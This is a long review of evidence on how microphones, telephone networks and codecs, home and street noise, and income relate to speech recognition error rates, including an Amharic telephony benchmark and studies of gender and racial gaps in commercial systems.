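Models trained on a poor device may also transfer to good devices better than models trained on a good device transfer to poor ones. The webcam-trained model had the lowest average error of the models Huang and colleagues trained on a single device. In Libri-Adapt, the model trained on the Matrix Voice had a WER of at most 16.06% on any other microphone, while every model trained on another microphone had a WER above 20% on the Matrix Voice. Tipaksorn and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale. Their model trained only on a microphone near the mouth had a WER of 97.95%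 on the speakerphone at three metres, against 60.17% for a model trained on that speakerphone. A developer who collects speech only on good equipment therefore risks high error rates for users with worse equipment, even if the recordings still contain the words.

### Evidence that the microphone matters little

Milde and Köhn (2018), in *Open Source Automatic Speech Recognition for German*, tested a system on sentences that volunteers had read aloud into several microphones at once. The top four rows of the table come from devices one metre from the speaker. The Kinect, Microsoft's motion-sensing accessory, supplied two versions of the same recording.

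| Microphone | WER |
|---|---|
| Kinect, without its noise processing | 15.03% |
| Samson studio microphone | 15.18% |
| Yamaha simple USB table microphone | 15.77% |
| Kinect, with its own processing | 20.86% |
| Laptop microphone beside a noisy fan | 63.41% |

Three quite different microphones had error rates within one point of each other. The Kinect's processing added almost six points, although the capsules, position and speech were the same. Milde and Köhn heard a "tin can effect" in the processed version, probably from noise suppression, and the automatic gain control made the beginnings of some sentences hard to understand. The laptop's result is mostly due to the fan, but it is still relevant to users because a laptop's microphone often sits close to its fan.

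In a Mandarin test, speech recognition made fewer errors on Android recordings than on iPhone recordings. *AISHELL-1* (Bu, Du and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a system trained on a high-quality microphone and tested on 20 speakers recorded in parallel on that microphone and several phones. The character error rate was 7.62% on the high-quality microphone, 10.09% on Android phones and 10.90% on iPhones. Android had a lower error rate than the iPhone with all three versions of the system. In the Hakka recordings, the iPhone had the lower error rate every time, by at most 0.22 points. Both differences are small compared with the gap between the phones and the high-quality microphone in the Mandarin test, and some of that gap comes from training only on the high-quality microphone.

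Buccoli, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of automotive microphone frequency response characteristics and noise conditions*, found that no characteristic of a microphone's frequency response changed WER, but noisier driving conditions produced more errors. They simulated how 20 sentences would sound at a hands-free microphone in three cars and added noise from real drives. They then passed the result through 113 digital filters, each imitating one microphone's response, and transcribed the files with the smallest Whisper model.

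The researchers suggest that Whisper may be robust to such changes, or that the test sentences may have been in its training data. Their method also leaves out much of what makes a microphone poor. Each filter weakens speech and noise equally, so the SNR at every frequency stays the same. A real microphone with a weak response adds its own hiss after weakening the sound, and that hiss can mask faint consonants. The simulation also has no gain control, clipping or noise suppression.

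The car study is therefore good evidence that an uneven frequency response does little harm by itself, but weak evidence about complete devices. In a Mic2Mic experiment on recognizing single command words, correcting for measured differences in frequency response recovered less of the lost accuracy than using a neural network that learned to make one microphone's recordings resemble another's. So those devices probably differed in more than frequency response.

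### Does a cheaper device mean more errors?

"Device" means something different in almost all of these results. In the car study it means only the microphone's frequency response. In the replay experiments it means a set of microphone capsules with its built-in software, at a fixed short distance. In the Thai meetings it also includes the device's position in the room, and for the German laptop it includes the fan.

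*Lahjoita puhetta* (2022), a collection of speech donated by Finnish volunteers, reports a WER of 24.57% on phone recordings and 27.27% on computer recordings. The researchers suspect that phones record speech better. But the volunteers chose their own devices, so the gap may also reflect differences in age, dialect or room between phone and computer users.

None of these studies relates the price of a phone to WER. Mic2Mic gives prices, but for hobbyists' microphones. Its $5 microphone had far fewer errors than the $55 one and slightly more than the $80 one. In the German test, a simple table microphone was within 0.6 points of a studio microphone. Bu and colleagues list the phones they used, including the Samsung Galaxy S6 and OPPO A33, but give only one error rate for all the Android phones.

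Anyone could do a rough test by running the recordings that Salvi and colleagues published through an ASR model and comparing the error rates with the phones' prices. The recordings have transcripts and contain the same sentences by 30 speakers on each of the 20 phones. The test would cover only phones three metres from a loudspeaker in an echo-free chamber, and it would not show who owns which phone.

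## Speech over telephone networks: the Amharic benchmark

The microphone tests used recordings as the device saved them. In a phone call, the sound also crosses a network that narrows its frequency range, compresses it and sometimes loses parts of it. *TeleASR-Amharic* (Marilign, Molero and colleagues, 2026) measured how this damage affects the word error rate (WER) of speech recognition in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages. Developers have far less transcribed speech in Amharic than in English, so both the phone line and the shortage of training data could raise the error rate.

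### What a telephone line leaves out

Traditional telephone networks carry frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice* (Monson, Hunter and colleagues, 2014) traces this limit partly to listening tests at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research branch. Listeners' accuracy was still about 95% when engineers removed everything above 4,000 Hz.

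A line with this range needs only 8,000 samples a second. Before sampling, the phone filters out everything above 4,000 Hz, because those frequencies would otherwise appear in the file as false low ones. This removes most of the energy of some consonants. Monson and colleagues review one set of recordings of 20 English speakers in which the energy peaked at around 7,000 Hz for "s", 8,000 Hz for "f" and 4,000 Hz for "sh". Over the phone, the "s" in "sin" and the "f" in "fin" both become a faint hiss. To tell them apart, a listener or a model has to rely on the loudness of the hiss, the start of the vowel and the rest of the sentence, which offers little help with a surname or an account code.

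Converting the call to 16,000 samples a second cannot restore the frequencies the filter removed, because software calculates the new values from the stored ones. If two sounds differed only above 4,000 Hz, the filter made them identical, and they stay identical after conversion. Neural networks that fill in the missing frequencies can only estimate them, which may be why they raised WER in the tests on Indian languages.

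### Compression and lost packets

A codec is a method for compressing sound and rebuilding it at the other end. G.711, the standard codec of traditional telephone networks, only rounds each sample to one of 256 unevenly spaced levels. It uses 1,280 bits for 20 milliseconds of speech, compared with 5,120 for a 16-bit, 16,000 Hz recording. AMR-NB, a codec for mobile calls, uses between 95 and 244 bits. Mobile codecs need so few because they send a few numbers describing the shape of the vocal tract and a few more describing the sound that passes through it, instead of the sound wave itself. The receiving phone builds a similar sound from these numbers.

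Heavier compression does more damage. *Q-BWE* (2026), a study of software that fills in missing high frequencies, found results fairly stable under G.711 and much worse under AMR-NB. In the Hindi speech recognition tests in *Factors affecting ASR performance*, removing everything above 3,400 Hz without compression left WER close to that of the original audio, but encoding with GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile codec, did not. This comparison suggests that compression does more harm than limited bandwidth, although the paper concludes that limited bandwidth is the most harmful factor.

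Timing errors show a different pattern. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) compares programs that locate the start and end of each word in a recording. For one program, reducing the audio to 8,000 samples a second increased the average error from 30.1 to 52.7 milliseconds, and adding GSM compression made no further difference. Another program's error rose only from 35.6 to 36.5 milliseconds. The effect of a narrow frequency range therefore depends on the task and the model.

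Networks send speech in short packets, often 20 milliseconds long. During a live call, the receiving phone cannot wait long for a missing packet, so it fills the gap with silence or repeats the last packet. In *Q-BWE*, repeating the packet generally gave better scores for perceived quality, while silence could keep the waveform closer to the original. Neither method recovers the missing sound, and losing ten packets in a row (200 milliseconds) can remove a whole syllable.

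### How the benchmark imitates a phone line

Marilign and colleagues began with recordings of customer calls to Ethio Telecom, on which ASR models made many errors, especially with numbers. They could not publish the calls because the recordings contain names, phone numbers and payment details. Instead, they generated scripted conversations from support material and paid eight people to read them aloud, each using a smartphone in the same studio. Reviewers rejected recordings with too much background noise, which left 30.6 hours of speech.

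The researchers then altered the recordings in software to imitate the damage they had heard in real calls. The table shows the WER of Ethio-ASR-Amharic, the model with the lowest average error in the benchmark.

| Condition | Change to the studio recording | WER |
|---|---|---|
| Studio | None | 40.57% |
| Distant microphone | Volume lowered by 15 dB | 40.59% |
| Room noise | Faint steady noise | 42.74% |
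| Harsh surroundings | Volume lowered by 12 dB, stronger noise, level rising and falling | About 46% |
| "Wideband" phone | Only 200–3,500 Hz kept, loudness evened out, faint noise and electrical hum | 49.29% |
| Random phone channel | Phone effects that vary between recordings | 50.67% |
| 2G with packet loss | Only 400–2,500 Hz kept, 8,000 samples a second, distortion, heavy noise, hum, one to three gaps of 50–200 milliseconds | 79.36% |

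(The figure for harsh surroundings follows from the model's average across all conditions.)

For the same speakers and sentences, error increases from 40.57% to 79.36%. The abstract gives a larger increase, from 23% to 79%, because the 23% comes from WAXAL, a separate collection of African speech on which the model was already trained.

Some of the simulated conditions are worse than their labels suggest. Real wideband calls carry sound up to about 7,000 Hz, so a condition that stops at 3,500 Hz is closer to an ordinary narrowband call. The 2G condition is harsher than a standard 2G call, which carries frequencies up to about 3,400 Hz. The descriptions of the test conditions also mention no real mobile codec, and Marilign and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may miss codec effects. The 79% is best read as the result of a very bad connection.

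Accuracy on clean speech was a poor guide to accuracy on degraded speech, as in the noise tests by Shah and colleagues. One of the largest models in Omnilingual ASR, Meta's family of models for more than 1,600 languages, had the lowest WER on the studio recordings, at 31.59%, but its WER was 84.33% in the "wideband" phone condition. Another version of the same size had the lowest WER in the 2G condition, at 68.03%.

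The absolute error rates are less certain than the increases. GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, supported the research and has published results for what appears to be an earlier version of the benchmark. In those results, Ethio-ASR-Amharic had a WER of 13.36% on studio speech and 50.18% on 2G with packet loss. That studio WER is about a third of the newer one, but the increase is similar, at 37 percentage points compared with 39.

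### How much training restores

Marilign and colleagues then trained Ethio-ASR-Amharic further on 1,115 hours of Amharic, including 398 hours transcribed by software and about 426 hours from four regional dialects. For some versions of the model, they also passed 10% or 40% of the training recordings through their simulated channels.

The best version combined the larger dataset with alterations to 10% of the recordings. It cut WER in the 2G condition from 79.4% to 60.7% but raised it slightly on WAXAL, from 23.2% to 25.8%.

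Adding unaltered speech to the training data helped more than altering the speech already in it. Extra speech therefore seems to help a model recognize speech over a poor telephone line, even when the extra speech was not recorded over one. This could be because a model trained on more Amharic words and sentences can fill in more of what the line removed.

The drop of almost 19 points overstates how much the additional training reduced errors caused by phone conditions, because it also lowered errors on the unaltered studio speech. The training audio was altered using the same set of simulations as the test audio. A model can adapt to the particular noise and distortion in a simulation, so the improvement on real calls could be smaller.

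### Network, handset or language

The benchmark isolates the effect of the simulated network well because the speakers, words and original recordings stay the same. It does not separate the effects of the network's parts, since the 2G condition changes the frequency range, loudness, distortion and noise and adds gaps, all at once. The gaps remove at most 0.6 seconds from an average recording of about seven seconds, but they could still cause a much larger share of the errors because one gap can spoil a whole word.

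The benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of handsets, because all the speakers used smartphones and some callers depend on basic phones. The "distant microphone" condition reduces the volume of speech and background sound together, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same and the small change in WER is unsurprising. Real distance would have lowered that ratio and added echoes.

Error rates for Amharic were high even before the audio was degraded. The model that did best on average got about 40% of the words wrong on studio recordings, although unfamiliar telecom vocabulary and the scoring of numbers may account for part of this. Models trained on less Amharic did far worse. In GSMA's table, the small version of Whisper had a WER of 151.7% on studio speech. MMS, an older multilingual model from Meta, went from 81.07% on studio speech to 89.2% in the 2G condition. MMS already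 got most words wrong on studio speech, so its small increase is not evidence of robustness.

*Ethio-ASR* (Abdullah, Azime and colleagues, 2026) presents models whose training data included about 190 hours of Amharic speech, and it describes another difficulty. Amharic has ejective consonants, which speakers make by pushing out air trapped above the closed vocal cords, and one of these is a form of "s". Such sounds are uncommon in the languages that dominate the early training of large multilingual models. A model may therefore have learned these consonants poorly and also receive them through a channel that cuts off high frequencies. The benchmark does not report results by consonant, so it does not show whether the two problems reinforce each other.

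Two additional tests would help to separate the causes. Passing English recordings through the same simulations would show how much the damage raises the error rate of a model with abundant training data. Asking Amharic speakers to transcribe the damaged recordings would show how many words are still recoverable. Janak, Dozier and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing*, made the second kind of comparison in English. They compressed synthetic speech with two codecs, one of them for emergency radio, and corrupted the compressed data with bursts of errors. Twenty-nine people and several ASR setups based on Whisper and Google's service transcribed licence plates spelled out in the radio alphabet ("Alfa", "Bravo"). People were more accurate than every ASR setup, especially when the bursts were long, so people can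 recover words from damaged audio that a model misses. However, the people knew they were listening for licence plates and the ASR models did not, although a program matched the models' output to the closest word in the radio alphabet.

### The same words over a call and three messaging apps

In a smaller experiment over real networks, Sharma, Naik and G (2026), in *SW-ASR*, recorded the same 30 English command words over a mobile call and as voice messages in WhatsApp, WeChat and Facebook Messenger. They transcribed each word with Whisper's base model and Vosk, an open-source recognizer, and kept one of the two outputs. A language model, given some context and a few examples, then picked the best match from the list of possible words.

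| Channel | Correct words, ASR alone | Correct words, with language model |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset of clear recordings | 49% | 86% |
| Facebook Messenger | 42% | 71% |
| WhatsApp | 28% | 69% |
| WeChat | 20% | 73% |
| Mobile call | 11% | 51% |

The call was the worst channel in both columns. With the language model, the three apps were within four points of one another, while the call was 18 points worse than the closest app. This is plausible because an app can send a voice message as a complete file and resend any missing part, whereas a live call has to continue without it.

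The experiment is too small to estimate the difference reliably. Sharma and colleagues collected ten recordings of each word from each participant and 300 recordings per platform, which implies at most one participant per platform. Each channel also used separate utterances of the words, so differences in pronunciation may explain some of the gaps. Single words are also especially hard to recognize because the model has no surrounding sentence to help it infer a missing consonant.

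### Why telephone codecs degrade women's speech more

The same phone line may degrade one caller's speech more than another's. Altwlkany, Kuric and Lacic (2025), in *On the Language and Gender Biases in PSTN, VoIP and Neural Audio Codecs*, passed English recordings of 630 Americans through telephone, internet and neural codecs. They then used software that compares the sound before and after to estimate the quality a listener would perceive.

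Quality fell more for women than for men with every codec. The gap, measured as the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 1.24 and 1.18 for the two versions of G.711. It was 1.06 for G.729A, a telephone codec that compresses more heavily. For Opus, the internet codec, it was 0.87 at 8 kilobits a second and 0.23 at 24. G.711 is still very common. Infobip, the communications company where the researchers work, used it for about 4.3 billion calls in the second half of 2024.

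Altwlkany and colleagues suggest that the rules of telephone codecs fit men's voices better. This explanation is less convincing for G.711, which shows the largest gap between men and women but has no model of the voice and only rounds each sample. The narrow frequency range of telephone lines is a more likely cause. In the recordings that Monson and colleagues review, the energy of "sh" and its voiced counterpart peaked at 3,300 Hz for men and 4,300 Hz for women, so a telephone line keeps the men's peak and removes the women's. The smaller gap for Opus at 24 kilobits a second, a rate high enough to carry wideband speech, fits this explanation.

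Lin and colleagues cite the finding as an example of technical bias, in which a seemingly neutral design choice harms one group more than another. The study measured sound quality and not WER, so it is still unknown whether this bias leads to more transcription errors. GSMA's page for the Amharic benchmark reports higher error rates for women in every condition, with average gaps of 3.77 to 13.64 percentage points. The gap also appears in undamaged studio speech, so the phone line cannot be the only cause. With eight speakers, a few individual voices could produce such a gap, and the Amharic training data that Abdullah and colleagues used contained 106 hours of men's speech and 84 hours of women's.

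Altwlkany and colleagues also compared speakers by age, dialect region, race and education, and found no meaningful difference in how much the codecs reduced speech quality. Education is one part of socioeconomic status, so this is some evidence that a codec does not itself degrade poorer callers' speech more. Poorer callers could still lose more speech if they make more of their calls on old networks or weak connections.

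## Neighbourhood noise, household equipment and income

The experiments on noise, microphones and phone lines show how recording conditions affect WER, but not who records in bad conditions. Most of the evidence on who does comes from public health and telecommunications researchers, who were studying illness or internet access, not speech recognition.

### Noise outdoors

*Race/Ethnicity, Socioeconomic Status, Residential Segregation, and Spatial Variation in Noise Exposure* (Casey, Morello-Frosch and colleagues, 2017) compares estimated outdoor noise with census data from 2006 to 2010 across the United States, apart from Alaska and Hawaii. The noise estimates come from a model that other researchers had trained on 1.5 million hours of sound measurements from 492 sites. The model predicts the sound level in each 270-metre square of the map from terrain, climate, land cover and human activity.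 Casey and colleagues averaged these predictions over 214,105 census block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. The model's inputs did not include residents' income or race, so the estimates have no built-in link to either.

The table gives median noise levels for urban areas in A-weighted decibels (dBA), which account for the ear's lower sensitivity to very low and very high sounds. Each figure is the level that outdoor noise exceeds for 10% of a summer day, so it describes the louder moments. In a linguistically isolated household, nobody over 14 speaks English very well.

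| Group | Noise | Compared with | Noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households in the lowest-income quarter | 54.5 dBA | Other households | 52.6 dBA | 1.9 dB |
| People below the poverty line | 54.0 dBA | People above it | 52.8 dBA | 1.2 dB |
| Linguistically isolated households | 54.8 dBA | Other households | 52.9 dBA | 1.9 dB |
| Renters | 54.2 dBA | Owners | 52.5 dBA | 1.7 dB |
| Black residents | 54.2 dBA | White residents | 52.3 dBA | 1.9 dB |
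| Hispanic residents | 54.1 dBA | White residents | 52.3 dBA | 1.8 dB |

A difference of 1.9 dB means about 55% more sound power, but it is small compared with the variation within each group. Levels were between 52.4 and 56.5 dBA for half of the households in the lowest-income quarter, and between 50.4 and 54.5 dBA for half of the other households. The difference was larger between neighbourhoods at the extremes of poverty. In models that adjusted for population density, typical night-time noise was 46.9 dBA where half the residents were poor and 44.0 dBA where none were.

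Noise was highest in the poorest neighbourhoods and fell as income rose to about the median. Above the median it levelled off or rose again, perhaps because some wealthier people choose to live near city centres and transport.

In other places the pattern is stronger, weaker or reversed. *Spatial modelling and inequalities of environmental noise in Accra, Ghana* reports a median level of 69 dBA in the poorest fifth of small census areas and 64 dBA in the wealthiest fifth. These levels can't be compared with the US ones because they cover the whole day and count evening and night noise more heavily. *Community daytime noise pollution and socioeconomic differences in Chicago, IL* tested ten socioeconomic variables across 77 communities and found a link only with income per person. Noise was higher in the second-poorest quarter of communities, which overlaps with interstate highway routes. *Social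 Inequalities in Environmental Noise Exposure*, a review of European evidence, found that people of lower status are generally exposed to more noise, but that in some countries wealthier people tend to live in city centres. Casey and colleagues cite a Paris study in which the most educated neighbourhoods were also the noisiest.

### What a two-decibel difference means for speech recognition

A 1.9 dB difference in street noise would probably cause few extra errors for someone talking indoors. Ordinary conversation is roughly 60 dBA at one metre, and a house with closed windows typically blocks 20 dB or more. Street noise of 54.5 dBA would then reach the room at about 35 dBA, leaving an SNR of around 25 dB, where the WER curve is almost flat.

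The same difference could raise WER outdoors. With a device one metre away, the SNR would be about 5.5 dB in the lowest-income quarter and 7.4 dB elsewhere. In the simulated rooms that Saini and colleagues tested, mean WER rose by about 2.6 percentage points for each decibel lost in this range, so a loss of 1.9 dB would add about five points. This is a rough estimate, because a street does not echo like a room and people raise their voices in noise.

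Income may affect the noise people hear at home more through their housing than through their street. *Pathways to Environmental Inequality*, a study of annoyance at traffic noise, argues that the noise that matters to residents is the noise indoors, which depends on their housing. Casey and colleagues suggest that wealthier people can buy protection such as triple-paned windows, so they may hear less noise than poorer people on equally loud streets. If a poorer household's windows let in 10 dB more than a richer household's, that difference, which a map of outdoor sound cannot show, would be several times larger than the difference in street noise.

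Noise maps also describe areas, so they give little information about individual exposure. Casey and colleagues assigned every resident of a block group the same noise level. *Exposure differences in railway noise, vibration, area-level socioeconomic conditions and migration density* found less railway noise in better-off parts of southwest Sweden, but cautions against concluding that people with particular characteristics are necessarily more exposed. The poorest household in a neighbourhood may live beside the main road or far from it.

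In a newer US study, *Racial and ethnic inequities to noise pollution from transportation- and work-related sources*, Shkembi, Patel and colleagues (2025) combined a government map of transport noise with estimates of how loud people's jobs are. They estimate that 14.3% of Americans live with transport noise above 55 dBA, averaged over 24 hours, and that 14.5% of workers face more than 85 dBA over an eight-hour shift. They divided the neighbourhoods of each metropolitan area into fifths by their share of racial and ethnic minority residents. The proportion of workers in these loud jobs was 24% higher in the top fifth than in the bottom fifth, while the proportion of residents exposed to transport noise was 9% higher.

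Workplace noise of 85 dBA would be about 25 dB louder than ordinary speech one metre from the microphone, and ASR would fail for any speaker. The gap between groups at work would then come from how many people in each group have such jobs and need to use ASR in them.

### Noise inside the home

Sound levels inside homes had no clear link with income in a study of families in the New York area. For *Socioeconomic Status, the Home Language Environment, Noise Exposure, and the Mismatch Response*, Simon, Azofra Macarron and colleagues (2026) gave mothers a small recorder for their six-month-old baby to wear in a shirt pocket for a day. Software calculated the average sound level and counted the adult words and conversational exchanges near the baby.

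Among the 115 families with income data, an income one standard deviation higher was associated with a sound level only 0.06 standard deviations higher (p = 0.51). Families with more educated parents had slightly lower sound levels, but this link was not statistically significant either. The study recruited mothers with a wide range of education, and about 27% of those who reported an income were below the poverty line. A sample of this size can rule out a strong link, but it could easily miss a modest one.

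The average sound level is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a recording is for ASR, because it includes speech as well as noise. Higher-income families spoke more words per hour near the baby, so more of the sound in their homes was probably speech. A poorer home with the same average level could therefore have a lower SNR. Simon and colleagues adjusted for the number of conversational exchanges, which reduces this problem, and they suggest that future studies measure the ratio of speech to noise. They also advised mothers to record on a day when they would be with the baby most of the time, which may differ from an ordinary day.

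Television is a likely source of competing speech. *INSIGHT responsive parenting intervention reduces infant's screen time and television exposure* reports a trial in which the television was on for an average of 4.0 hours a day when the children were 44 weeks old and 6.6 hours at two and a half. Among 44-week-olds whose mothers had not received the parenting advice, it was on for 5.8 hours a day if the mother was unmarried and 3.6 hours if she was married, though marital status is only loosely related to income. *Preschool Minority Children's Persian Vocabulary Development* cites a survey of US homes in which poor families had almost six hours of background television a day.

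*Socioeconomic differences in children's television viewing trajectory*, which followed about 3,500 children, found that 17.2% of two-year-olds from low-income households watched television for an hour or more a day, compared with 6.2% from high-income households. At age nine the figures were 74.9% and 65.1%. These figures cover children's viewing, so they are a weak guide to how long a television runs in the background while someone dictates a message.

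The link with income is not universal. In Colombia in 2005, *Television viewing and its association with overweight in Colombian children* found that 44% of children in the lowest socioeconomic level watched television for two hours or more a day, compared with 66.5% at the middle and high levels. This may be because fewer of the poorest households had a television.

Crowding is the least supported part of the argument. Poorer households often have less space, and a phone in a home with more people per room would probably pick up more competing speech. But none of these studies measured how often other people talk within range of a household's devices. In the New York recordings, richer families produced more adult speech near the baby, which suggests the opposite pattern.

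### Phones and networks

Income affects which phones people own, at least in poorer countries. According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025), the cheapest new phone with internet access cost a median of $54 across low- and middle-income countries in 2024. That was about 16% of average monthly income, but 48% for the poorest fifth of people and 87% for the poorest fifth in Sub-Saharan Africa. It was 23% for women and 12% for men. In September 2026 GSMA warned that the cost of smartphone components was rising sharply, which could make phones less affordable.

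Many people online use older technology. Up to 60% of mobile internet users in Sub-Saharan Africa have a 3G smartphone or a feature phone, a simpler handset with limited internet functions. In the Middle East and Africa, more than a third of phones shipped had a wholesale price below $100.

The type of phone may affect WER more through the network than through the microphone. An old handset can restrict calls to 2G or 3G networks, and 2G compression raises WER. A phone's price is a poorer guide to WER than the networks it supports, because the microphone experiments found no consistent relationship between price and WER. Buyers may not choose phones by sound quality. GSMA asked them how much they valued 13 phone features, including battery life and the camera but not the microphone.

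The poorest people may be missing from ASR tests. About two-thirds of people who have mobile broadband coverage but do not use it have no phone of their own, and 9% of the world's population gets online only by sharing or borrowing a phone. A dataset collected through a smartphone app therefore excludes many of the speakers with the worst equipment, and any gap in error rates between income groups would be smaller in that dataset than in the whole population.

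These figures cover low- and middle-income countries. In the United States, where researchers have done much of the work on gaps between speaker groups, most people with low incomes own a smartphone. Differences there are more likely to be in the phone's age, price or condition.

There is no direct evidence linking a person's income, through the device they own, to their WER. Lin and colleagues list "channel bias as a demographic proxy" among the ways bias enters speech systems, meaning that the quality of the recording channel can stand in for the speaker's social group. Researchers could measure the effect of devices by asking people across the income range to read the same sentences into their own phone and a reference phone at the same time. The difference in WER between the two transcripts would show how much each person's phone affects their error rate, whatever their accent.

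### Amazon's comparison of ZIP codes

Companies that run voice assistants can use much larger collections of speech to look for gaps in accuracy. At Amazon, Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, analysed 4.5 million hours of US English speech to a voice assistant. They did not know who the speakers were, so they used each device's location to estimate its ZIP code (US postal area).

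They then used census data to split ZIP codes into two cohorts for each demographic category. The "bottom cohort" contained every ZIP code where at least 75% of residents belonged to the category, and the "top cohort" contained the rest. They kept the category with the largest gap between the two cohorts in the model's confidence in its own transcripts. Its bottom cohort contained 431 of 41,696 ZIP codes. The paper does not name the category, so the result cannot be read as a gap between income groups.

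Dheram and colleagues had people transcribe about two hours of speech from the bottom cohort and 31 hours from the top cohort. They defined the gap as

WER gap = (bottom WER − top WER) / top WER

The baseline model made 56.3% more errors on speech from the bottom cohort than on the same amount of speech from the top cohort. One attempted remedy was to add machine-transcribed speech from the bottom ZIP codes, which raised those ZIP codes' share of the training data from 0.8% to 9%. Another was to give the model an extra input stating which cohort the speaker belonged to, so that it could adjust to each cohort.

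| Model | WER gap | Change in bottom WER | Change in top WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 56.3% | | |
| More speech from bottom ZIP codes | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Cohort as extra input | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

The extra speech cut the gap by 17.9% and the cohort input cut it by 31.6%, but the bottom cohort's own WER fell by only 5% and 10%. Part of the narrowing came from a slightly higher WER in the top cohort. If the top cohort's WER had stayed the same, the gap would have shrunk by about 14% and 28%. The paper gives no absolute error rates, so it is unclear how many words these changes represent. The baseline model has 39 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the size of the gap may be quite different in today's systems.

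### What ZIP codes cannot separate

People in the same ZIP code may share an accent, live near the same highway and own similar devices, so a gap between ZIP codes could come from any of these. Dheram and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to speech, with some justification. They compared the two cohorts' signal-to-noise ratios and the kinds of requests people made, to rule these out as causes. They also removed the 3.9% of recordings with the lowest confidence, which were typically noise. Everyone used the same company's assistant, so devices probably varied less than phones do.

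These checks are weaker than they look because the paper does not report the SNR figures and reports only that the kinds of requests were similar. An average SNR also misses much of the effect of echo or competing speech. Removing the noisiest recordings may have hidden some of the effect of noise in ordinary use.

Human transcribers also found the bottom cohort harder to transcribe. Three people transcribed each recording independently, and all three versions differed for 26.2% of recordings from the bottom cohort and 16.9% from the top cohort. Dheram and colleagues suggest that the transcribers were less familiar with the bottom cohort's speech, but lower-quality recordings could produce the same result.

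In a further test, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the cohorts apart by sound. It assigned only 40% of the additional training recordings from the bottom ZIP codes to the bottom cohort. They conclude that only some speakers in these ZIP codes have the speech characteristics associated with those areas, which may explain why combining the two remedies did not help. But the classifier may also have learned the sound of rooms and microphones.

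Grouping speakers by voice avoids relying on where they live. Dheram and colleagues computed a numerical summary of each speaker's voice from the assistant's wake word, sorted the speakers into 50 clusters and selected the 10% of clusters in which the model was least confident. With an earlier model, this cohort had a WER gap of 65.0%, compared with 41.7% for the ZIP-code cohort, and it covered 10% of speakers instead of 0.8%. This method is better at finding people whom the system serves badly but no better at explaining why, since the researchers did not analyse what the speakers in those clusters had in common. Meta's Fair-Speech dataset provides labels for each speaker's own income, which also avoid relying on neighbourhoods but do not measure noise or devices.

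### Confounder or mediator

Even with perfect information about noise, researchers would have to decide what to do with it. Suppose a system has a WER of 8% in quiet and 20% in noise for everyone. Group A records in noise 20% of the time and Group B 50% of the time. If all recordings are equally long, the averages are

Group A: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 20% = 10.4%

Group B: 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 20% = 14%

The system's average error is 3.6 points higher for Group B, which is how much worse the product works for them in daily life. At equal noise the gap is zero, so the system recognizes the two groups' speech equally well under the same conditions.

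Which figure matters depends on where the noise came from. If Group B has less money and therefore lives in noisier homes, noise is a mediator, a step by which low income leads to more errors. Comparing the groups only at equal noise would then hide a real disadvantage. If the researchers happened to record Group A in a library and Group B at a street market, noise is a confounder. The 3.6 points would then reflect the researchers' choice of places, and only the comparison at equal noise would be informative. The recordings could be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how people live and how the researchers collected the data.

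Shkembi and colleagues faced the same choice when they studied how much more noise racial and ethnic minority neighbourhoods have. They reasoned that low income and education could be confounders but were likely mediators, so they left them out of their main analysis, which estimated the total effect. When they added these factors to estimate the direct effect, the differences between neighbourhoods generally shrank. For neighbourhoods with many Asian residents, the link with high combined noise changed from negative to slightly positive.

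In the invented example, training that lowers WER in noise from 20% to 12% would bring the two groups' average WERs to 8.8% and 10%. This would cut the gap from 3.6 percentage points to 1.2 without using any information about the groups.

No single figure describes the gap at equal noise if noise harms one group's speech more, as the experiment with synthetic accents suggests it can. Suppose Group B's WER in noise is 24% instead of 20%, so that the gap is zero in quiet and four points in noise. If both groups recorded in noise 20% of the time, as Group A does, the gap would be 0.8 points. If both did so 50% of the time, as Group B does, it would be two points. The full gap in daily life would be 5.6 points, so even the larger adjusted figure leaves out more than half of it.

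## Interviews on tape and on digital recorders: the African American English corpus

Low income can lead to more recognition errors through noise at home, but a recording can also be poor because of the equipment researchers used. This second problem affects the best-known evidence of a racial gap in speech recognition, part of which comes from interviews recorded on cassette tape.

### Five commercial systems and 115 speakers

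*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested the ASR services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The interviews with Black speakers come from the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection that linguists use to study African American English (AAE). AAE is the family of English varieties that many Black Americans speak, with its own regular grammar and pronunciation. The interviews with white speakers come from a similar collection, Voices of California.

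The researchers extracted passages of 5 to 50 seconds in which only the interviewee spoke. They matched the passages from the two collections by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 from each, or 19.8 hours in total. The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system, the most accurate, had a WER of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The gap was wider among men (41% and 21%) than among women (30% and 17%). About 23% of the Black speakers' passages had a WER above 50%, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' passages.

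Word choice seems unlikely to have caused the gap, although systems make more errors on words and sentences that were rare in their training text. Of the words each group used, 98% to 99% appeared somewhere in each system's transcripts, so they were in its vocabulary. Three public language models, which predict the next word of a text, also predicted the Black speakers' words better on average, partly because these speakers used fewer different words. The models did predict AAE grammar poorly. For GPT-2, one of the three, "he a pastor" was much less predictable than "he's a pastor".

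The researchers then found 206 phrases in the transcripts, each five to eight words long, that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and my mother was a". On these phrases, Microsoft's WER was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, Apple's was 28% and 12%, and the average across the five systems was about 19% and 10%. Koenecke and colleagues describe this gap as equally large, which is true in relative terms, since the WER for Black speakers is still about twice as high. The gap in percentage points falls from 16 to about 10, but this does not show that word choice explains the difference, because short, common phrases are easier to recognize for both groups.

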